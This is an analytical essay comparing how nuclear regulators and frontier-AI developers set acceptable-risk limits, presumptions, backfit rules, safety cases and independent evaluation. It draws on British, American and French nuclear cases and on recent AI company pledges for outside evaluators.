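OpenAI defines severe harm by how many people would have to be killed or injured, but doesn't state how likely such an event may be before it must withhold a model. By contrast, ONR's basic safety level for an accident that kills 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore right that AI thresholds are weaker in form. It is impossible to calculate whether they also allow more risk, because developers don't give a probability to compare with ONR's.

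A developer could reply that its first thresholds were guesses and that it would be foolish not to revise them. Anthropic's original policy required ASL-3 for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that leads to more testing, and explained that the original had partly been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more. Not all of its revisions loosened the policy. Anthropic also added thresholds, including one in 2024 for models that could speed up AI research and one in 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes.

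This reply is partly persuasive, since ONR also let EDF exceed an "arbitrary" limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston B, but only after EDF had produced new evidence. In its changelog, Anthropic says that self-copying at the level it first considered would not require ASL-3, but it gives no test results to support this. The change may be justified, but the changelog isn't enough to establish that.

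Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to move a provisional threshold. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). In the same edition that weakened its promise to pause, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

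## Fixing limits and presumptions outside the negotiation

Lawmakers and regulators can settle some questions about acceptable risk before a company has a particular reactor or AI model to defend. They have four main ways of doing this:

| Device | What it takes out of the negotiation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Whether a high cost excuses exceeding it | It goes out of date, or its author moves it |
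| Lower cut-off, below which inspectors ask for no more | Whether to reduce a small risk further | Operators miss cheap improvements |
| Presumption | Who has to prove the case | The argument moves to the exceptions |
| Rule on when requirements may change | Whether to reopen a settled standard | A thin margin stays thin |

Since Fingleton's review, the British government has been reconsidering its limits, cut-offs and presumptions. The best-known rule on changes is American.

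### A limit on the number of neighbours

*Too Close To Home* (2026), an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains the population test that a company must pass to build a nuclear power station in England or Wales. The company counts the people living within 30 kilometres of the site in rings one kilometre wide, which it divides into twelve slices. It weights the counts by distance, using the dose that people would receive from radioactive iodine after an accident if nobody took protective measures. The results must stay below two benchmarks, which correspond to 5,000 people per square kilometre in each slice and 1,000 in the full circle at each distance. A small, dense town near the reactor can therefore count for more than a larger population spread near the edge.

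A site either passes or fails, so the company can tell whether it qualifies. It can't offset one crowded slice with a better evacuation plan. But the benchmarks are the same for a reactor that is less likely to release iodine, and Fingleton wanted the UK government to revise them to reflect modern designs. The government has agreed, to make more sites suitable. People will still argue over the limit, but once, in public and for every developer, instead of at each site. The limit of 350 cracked bricks at Hunterston B was much easier to change, because EDF had written it and could propose another when a reactor exceeded it.

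The legal dose limits are absolute too, but well-run plants stay far below them, so they settle few real disputes.

### A presumption for small risks

Fingleton recommended that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and that ministers direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Fingleton considered going further and creating a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but decided that the direction would be enough. A safe harbour would let an operator refuse to discuss further improvements, whereas the direction would create a presumption that still lets the inspector ask for an improvement if they can prove the need for it.

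Inspectors now normally stop asking for improvements once a risk is below the basic safety objective, although the operator's duty to reduce risk continues. ONR put this more firmly in its July 2026 consultation, saying that inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements" when a plant meets the new focus levels.

Suppose a plant gives each of its 1,000 neighbours a dose of 0.05 mSv a year, and £50,000 of shielding would halve it. Assuming a 5% risk of death per sievert and an illustrative £2 million for each death prevented, the shielding is worth £2,500 a year, or £100,000 over 40 years. This is twice what it costs, so the operator's present duty would require it. An inspector using the old objective of 0.02 mSv could ask for the shielding, but one using the proposed level of 0.1 mSv should not. Under Fingleton's presumption, ONR would need a compelling reason to ask for it.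 It is unclear whether good value for money would count as one, so ONR and the operator might end up arguing about that.

The loss in this example is small, because the shielding would prevent only 0.05 deaths in 40 years. The inspector could probably do more good by spending the time on the reactor's emergency cooling, which is the best argument for a cut-off.

A presumption is more dangerous when it applies to accidents than to routine doses. An inspector can measure many routine doses, but the risk of an accident has to be calculated, usually by the operator. Before 2008, TEPCO calculated that most of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were more than 4 metres above the worst tsunami it expected. If the regulator had presumed that this margin was enough, it would have needed compelling evidence to demand more. Experts disputed the forecast behind the 15.7-metre wave, so it might not have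 qualified.

### Replacing gross disproportion

Fingleton also wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion, partly because he found the case law inconsistent. Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, had called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", but lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. Under Fingleton's test, a measure would have to be proportionate to the risk. Operators and inspectors would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

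In the earlier worked example, an £8 million safety system prevented £2 million of harm, and a disproportion factor of 10 obliged the operator to install it. If "proportionate" meant that the cost should roughly match the benefit, the operator could refuse. But the proposed test contains no ratio, so although it would favour operators more than the present one, they wouldn't know at what cost they could refuse a measure. An operator could also argue that an expensive measure would prevent a desirable activity, the building of the power station. This is close to arguing that it can't afford the measure, an argument ONR does not accept.

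In its March 2026 response, the UK government promised to legislate without reducing the protection of workers or the public. This will be difficult if the new test lets operators refuse measures they must take today. The government promised in one place to define "grossly disproportionate" and in another to clarify the definition of proportionality, so it is unclear whether the new test would keep the old phrase.

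### What Britain had changed by October 2026

The government asked an independent expert panel to define tolerable risk. The panel was to compare ONR with foreign nuclear regulators and with British regulators of other hazardous industries, and to consider whether ministers should direct ONR to adopt the presumption. The panel could not reconsider HSE's boundaries, the linear no-threshold assumption or the legal dose limits, so it was left mainly with the question of how ONR turns the boundaries into targets for nuclear sites.

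The panel missed its June 2026 deadline. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

ONR made more visible progress on relevant good practice. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) describes a new team that will run workshops to correct misunderstandings of the term among inspectors and companies. At the end of September, ONR published a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. In its announcement, ONR emphasised that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may look for it in approved codes, published guidance, international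 sources and industries outside the nuclear sector.

If an inspector cites Sizewell B, the operator might now cite a chemical works in reply. The longer list of sources gives operators more to argue with, but it doesn't stop the standard from rising, because the next plant may still set a more demanding example.

ONR's final principles and the government's changes to the law on proportionality were both due by the end of December. By early October neither appeared to be finished, so Britain's changes to how it judges acceptable risk still consisted mainly of guidance and drafts.

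### Whether ministers should decide

Fingleton wants ministers to define tolerable risk because it is a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. He says regulators have had to make this judgement because the government failed to. An elected minister has a better claim to make it than an inspector. Stephenson Harwood point out that governments make similar judgements about medicine and transport every day.

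The obvious objection is that the government that would direct ONR on risk also wants the power stations built. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers ask in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. Besides any direction on risk, ONR would face pressure from a statutory objective the government plans to give it, to further economic growth, climate and national security goals. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, told parliament in March that senior figures from government, regulators and industry would sit on a panel overseeing the reforms. Japan's regulator had a similar conflict of interest before the Fukushima accident.

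A general definition, published before any particular dispute, threatens ONR less than an instruction about one reactor. It would apply to every operator, and critics could challenge it in public. But the next minister could rewrite it, so a company planning a reactor that will run for 60 years has reason to worry. The chancellor who asked ONR for its reform plans in March had been replaced by the time ONR replied in September, according to World Nuclear News.

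### The American backfit rule

American law separates a minimum level of safety from improvements beyond it. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public but gives no figure for it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC generally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations.

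The NRC may consider cost when it asks for more than this, and its backfit rule limits what it can ask of existing plants. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC demands because of a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection, and that this increase justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this if the plant is breaking an existing requirement or the change is necessary for adequate protection.

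The rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas in Britain the operator has to justify refusing a safety measure. The NRC would find it hard to impose the £8 million system in the worked example, because it costs four times the value of the harm it prevents. The rule also limits ratcheting. If a new reactor has better filters, an American inspector can't demand them at an old one merely because they have become good practice.

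Regulators and operators can also dispute whether an exception applies. In 2015 NRC staff told Exelon, which ran the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, that its safety analysis for certain valves didn't comply with existing requirements. If the staff were right, the NRC did not need to justify the cost of a change. But the NRC had accepted Exelon's approach years earlier. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the agency withdrew its demand for a change.

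The same rule can leave a thin safety margin in place. After Fukushima, the NRC asked operators to recalculate the floods and earthquakes their plants might face, and at many sites the recalculated flood was worse than the one the plant was designed for. NRC staff drafted a regulation that would have required operators to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority preferred to deal with each plant separately, so further demands would generally have to satisfy the backfit rule. Jeff Baran, who dissented, objected that plants could go on preparing for outdated hazards.

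The majority's approach makes sense where the new flood is only slightly deeper. Where it is much deeper, the plant has lost margin even though no one changed a standard. The backfit rule then requires the regulator to justify restoring that margin. It would be safer to require the operator to justify running without it. The rule is also one-sided, because it applies only to new demands. The NRC did not have to pass the same test when it let valves leak more, as the Associated Press reported.

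In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months. His executive order called for "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design during construction. These would help the builder in the delay model, who gives way because arguing costs too much. They could also make it harder to correct a real mistake while the correction is still cheap. The concern about political control applies in the United States as well as Britain, since Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

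The burden of proof also mattered when the NRC proposed to keep the linear no-threshold assumption. In *Reconsidering LNT*, Devanney, who thinks the assumption is biological nonsense, quotes the NRC's explanation that there is "insufficient evidence to refute" it and complains that the agency offered no data on radiation harm. The NRC had in effect put the burden of proof on critics, although the assumption's supporters would have had just as much trouble proving their case.

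### Numerical limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed starting from an explicit limit on risk. A risk threshold might cap how much a model may increase the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold instead specifies the capabilities at which a model becomes too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues recommended that developers set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because they considered risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably. They also thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

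Alder and Birch, the two invented developers described earlier, disagreed about whether the risk of cyberattacks becomes unacceptable when a model completes 60 or 50 of 100 simulated break-ins. Suppose a regulator now gives both companies the same risk threshold. A model may add no more than a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. Alder works out its capability threshold as follows, again with invented figures:

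1. It expects 2,000 criminals a year to try to use the model for such an attack.
2. Its safeguards stop 95% of them, which leaves 100.
3. Each of the 100 can therefore have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.
4. Its experts think that a model with a score of 40 would give each criminal a 1 in 100,000 chance, and that the chance rises tenfold for every 20 points. The limit is therefore a score of 60.

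Birch uses the same method but expects about 6,300 criminals. About 315 of them would get past the safeguards, so each can have at most a 1 in 31,500 chance of success, which corresponds to a score of 50. The two companies' limits still differ by 10 points, although both have followed the regulator's threshold exactly. If Alder then claims that its safeguards stop 99.5% of criminals, its limit rises to 80.

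The regulator has decided how much risk is acceptable, but the companies can still choose what to assume about the number of criminals, how well the safeguards work and what a test score means. Nuclear operators have some of the same freedom when they estimate accident frequency, but ONR does not let each operator choose its own figure for the risk of death per sievert. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to use the same estimate of the number of criminals. The estimate might be wrong, but no company could adjust it to suit its model.

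Later research has tried to improve these estimates and connect them to developers' decisions. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) proposed that developers translate the risk they will tolerate into paired indicators of danger and control. When a model reaches a given capability level, its safeguards must reach a matching strength. Alder might have to stop 95% of criminals if its model scores 60, and 99.5% if it scores 80.

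SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, built nine models of cyberattacks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers asked human experts, and language models simulating experts, how an AI model's test scores would affect the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they caused. They then combined the answers in a simulation that expresses the uncertainty as a range.

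A regulator would have to decide which part of that range to compare with its limit. Suppose the middle estimate of a model's risk is 0.5% a year, but there is a one in twenty chance that the true figure is above 5%. The model meets a 1% limit if the regulator uses the middle estimate, but fails if the regulator wants to be 95% sure that the risk is below the limit. If the regulator leaves this choice until after it sees the results, the developer will have a reason to argue for the middle estimate.

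## Opening the negotiation to independent scrutiny

Limits and presumptions can narrow a dispute, but the regulator and the company usually settle the rest between themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed giving a third party a place in the negotiation. Safety engineers have focused on the safety case and on finding someone willing to argue against it.

### A third seat at the table

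The long relationships that help inspectors and firms cooperate also give the firms time to win the inspectors over. An earlier survey of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies relied less on prosecution when they regulated few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited more inspectors from that industry. Healthy cooperation and capture could explain these findings equally well.

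Regulators often try to prevent capture by moving inspectors around or giving them less discretion. Both measures damage cooperation too, because a new inspector has no history with the firm and one with little discretion has little to offer it. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to preserve the long relationship and let an outside group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, take part in it. The group would have:

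- access to all the information the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm.

The group could then prosecute a breach that the regulator had agreed to overlook, and might also find breaches sooner. In Scholz's enforcement game, discovering evasion after two years instead of four makes compliance cheaper for the firm than evasion.

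Firms can capture outside groups as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to guard against this through competition: in their simplest version, only one outside group has a seat in the negotiation, but rival groups can compete for it and members can replace a leader who gets too friendly with the firm. This would work better in a factory, where workers can see that a machine is missing a guard, than in a dispute about reactor physics. Few campaign groups could have checked EDF's earthquake model for Hunterston B, and their rivals would probably have had the same difficulty.

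Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for the third seat as purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals were therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

They also proposed a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to penalties if the firm won't cooperate, and can withdraw the firm's licence as a last resort. It moves back down when the firm improves. The intermediate steps matter because a fine is a more believable threat than closing a power station over one pump. The most severe sanction still helps, since the firm knows where repeated refusals could lead. A regulator with strong powers should therefore need to use them less often.

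Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* cites later research in support of this approach, including a 2016 review of studies on deterring corporate crime. Deterrence research is more relevant to the pyramid than to the third seat.

In Norway's offshore oil industry, unions discuss risk alongside the companies and the regulator, as Preben Lindøe describes in Le Coze and Journé's collection. Around 2000, after a period of intensive cost-cutting, the companies claimed that safety had never been better, while the unions said it had got worse. The regulator agreed with the unions. That autumn all three began meeting in a Safety Forum, although the companies' association was unenthusiastic. They also came to rely on a shared annual assessment of risk, based on accidents, near misses and perceived threats. This gave them less reason to argue about whose figures were right, though they could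 still disagree about what to do.

Lindøe thinks these arrangements helped the industry learn and adapt. But the forum had existed for almost two decades when Norway's Auditor General criticised the regulator in 2019, so including the unions in it evidently did not ensure that inspectors checked repairs.

Britain's recent reforms have not added another party to the negotiation. In *Ways of Working*, the UK government uses "stakeholder" to mean operators, regulators, designers and possible future operators, but not the people who live beside a nuclear plant.

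### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a Nimrod that caught fire after refuelling in mid-air. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from Haddon-Cave's 2009 report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

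Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. In a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork.

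Thirty years without a fatal fire is weak evidence against a rare fault. A fleet with a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal fire each year still has about a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The safety case was meant to find faults that the flying record could not reveal, but it used the record as a reason not to look very hard.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not correct this. Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without properly reading BAE's reports. Although QinetiQ was a separate company, it contributed little independent judgement.

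### Making someone argue the other side

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made a more general criticism of safety cases, including in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares her objections with Haddon-Cave's. One objection is confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to keep out of a safety case.

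In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that published data, including data from the North Sea oil industry, did not support Leveson's criticism, and that describing the limitations of safety cases doesn't show that they don't work. The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible objection but reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also think there is little empirical evidence about what safety cases achieve, which makes it hard for either side to win the argument.

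An independent reviewer is the usual remedy for confirmation bias, but helps less if they share the first team's assumptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two reviews misses 20% of serious errors. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the errors get past both. But if 10% of the errors rest on an assumption that both reviewers accept, about 11% get past both. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have been such an assumption.

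The reviewer may also be afraid of the client. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor whose client threatens to fire them and ruin their reputation unless they approve the system on time. The client might instead never hire them again, which would be harder to prove and could put almost as much pressure on them.

A more demanding remedy is to have a second team write the case against the system. Someone whose job was to explain how a Nimrod could catch fire would have had to look for places where fuel might leak onto hot pipes. Under one proposal for AI, reviewers would consider a "risk case" of this kind alongside the safety case. But Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant as a replacement for safety cases. That rejection is a reason for caution, but an AI developer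 could test the method at fairly little expense by planting a known fault in a system and seeing whether the second team found it.

Companies and regulators can also record each serious objection and the reason for rejecting it. At Davis-Besse, people later disagreed about whether the NRC's experts had been unanimous, and a record made at the time could have settled this. Keeping a record might discourage some staff from objecting if they expect their managers to hold the objection against them. On balance it still seems worthwhile, because it takes little effort and gives the next inspector a starting point.

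### Checks in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators already use several kinds of outside or repeated checks. There is more evidence about where these checks have failed than about how much they help.

#### Published assessments

ONR's reports on Hunterston B let outsiders see why it agreed to the restarts, what gap it found in EDF's evidence, and how EDF filled that gap. At Davis-Besse, the NRC set out its reasons only when it was already defending a decision that had gone badly.

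A published report usually appears after the decision, and it gives readers the inspector's account of a calculation rather than the computer model. Inspectors may be more careful if they know strangers will read their work, but this effect would be hard to measure.

#### A separate technical institute

For years France had one body, ASN, to make regulatory decisions and another, IRSN, to provide expert advice. This separation protected the advice from a regulator that wanted support for a decision it had already made. A combined authority, ASNR, replaced both on 1 January 2025 under a law passed in May 2024 (ASNR, 2025). According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the staff joining it numbered 1,600 from IRSN and 500 from ASN.

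The trade union confederation CGT opposed the merger of ASN and IRSN in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*, arguing that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. If an expert's manager wants to let a reactor restart, the expert may soften a criticism, and outsiders may never learn that an earlier draft was harsher.

The new authority has kept some separation between expert assessment and decision-making. ASN's last annual report describes internal rules on how they relate, which the authority presented to a parliamentary office before adopting them. The two organisations initially remained side by side within ASNR, and ASN also expected the new authority to have an ethics commission. Lorino still questions whether the earlier policy of openness to the public will continue, and whether cost and deadlines will take priority over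 safety.

Researchers could use the merger to test whether separation matters. They could compare how often the experts contradicted an operator, and how often the final decision departed from the experts' advice, before and after 2025. They would have to allow for changes in what operators asked for, and the authority's first two years probably include too few difficult decisions to support a conclusion.

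#### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what operators report. But its inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the significance of the boric acid.

Inspectors who work at the same plant every day also develop the close relationship with the operator that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. The NRC has traditionally limited how long an inspector may stay at one plant, which reduces the risk of capture but means losing an inspector who knows the plant.

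#### Periodic safety reviews

A review every ten years helps counter the "safe anyway" assumption, because the operator has to compare an old plant with current standards even if nothing has gone wrong. But the operator writes the review, so it may be as prone to confirmation bias as the original safety case.

The evidence on whether such demands make plants safer is inconclusive. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, some countries require operators to keep improving safety, while others require them to maintain it. The agency thinks all its member countries probably achieve much the same level of safety, but says this is difficult to prove quantitatively. In practice, both approaches require improvements when inspectors find a deficiency, which may be why their results look similar.

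#### Second opinions

Besides second opinions within ONR, *Ways of Working* allows the parties to consult other knowledgeable operators. These routes can correct one inspector's mistake or stubbornness, and the UK government wants people to be able to use them without fear of the consequences.

Operators would mainly use these routes to challenge demands they consider excessive. The procedure gives neighbours no equivalent way to argue that ONR has asked for too little. Challenges to ONR are also rare, so there is little experience to show whether second opinions improve its decisions.

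### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. OpenAI then made a similar pledge. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator present throughout could object while the developer could still change the training. This would partly answer the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

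Anthropic chose and will pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose business with Anthropic if Faculty's report is harsh, though this doesn't prove that Faculty will be lenient. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money but still depend on Anthropic for access.

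The companies and evaluators were still arguing in October about what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

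An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator would learn less from them even with full access to the building, whichever side is right about the dismissals.

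Six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, made a broader promise in the White House accord of 29 September. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reports that the companies have yet to settle who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will get and who they will report to. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor to answer a narrow question.

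Neither the accord nor the reported terms of the embedded evaluations let an outsider stop a release. The right to publish is important because the evaluator's main power is to make a release embarrassing.

State laws could take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028, so developers there would no longer decide whether to be audited. An annual audit could still come months after a release.

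California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to seek a review, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. New Zealand's leaky houses illustrate the risk of certifiers depending on the firms they check. California lawmakers have also considered a public registry of AI auditors. A registry would make it easier to identify auditors, but developers could still choose among them.

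Even a well-paid and completely independent evaluator may not know whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. For now, an evaluator can probably judge more reliably whether a developer followed its own procedures than whether those procedures were good enough.

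### Secrecy, delay and the auditor's fee

Developers have some good reasons to restrict what evaluators publish. A full account of how a model broke into a computer could help criminals do the same, and details of its training could help a competitor. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A regulator could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted version, in which the evaluator explains how much the deletions affect the conclusions. But no federal regulator in the United States is responsible for receiving the full report.

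Developers are also considering having their staff observe embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Barring concurrent work would protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder to notice when one developer's safeguards are weaker than another's.

If a developer releases a model every three months, a four-week outside review that starts when the model is finished would take up about a third of the time between releases. An embedded evaluator can do much of the work during training, so the delay should be shorter. Serious findings will still delay a release, which is part of the review's purpose.

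The auditor's dependence on the client may be easier to fix, because the company can pay without controlling the work. In another chapter of Le Coze and Journé's collection, Julia Black describes how British financial regulators can order a firm to appoint an outside reviewer under Section 166. The regulator sets the reviewer's task and the firm pays. Black also warns regulators against assuming that third parties are neutral experts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had built credit ratings into their rules, although they didn't regulate the agencies that produced the ratings.

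In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a stronger separation between auditors and the factories they audit. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

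Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so rechecking an AI auditor's work would be harder. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. CNBC describes AI evaluation as the work of a handful of small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and some of them already work with the developers they would have to judge.
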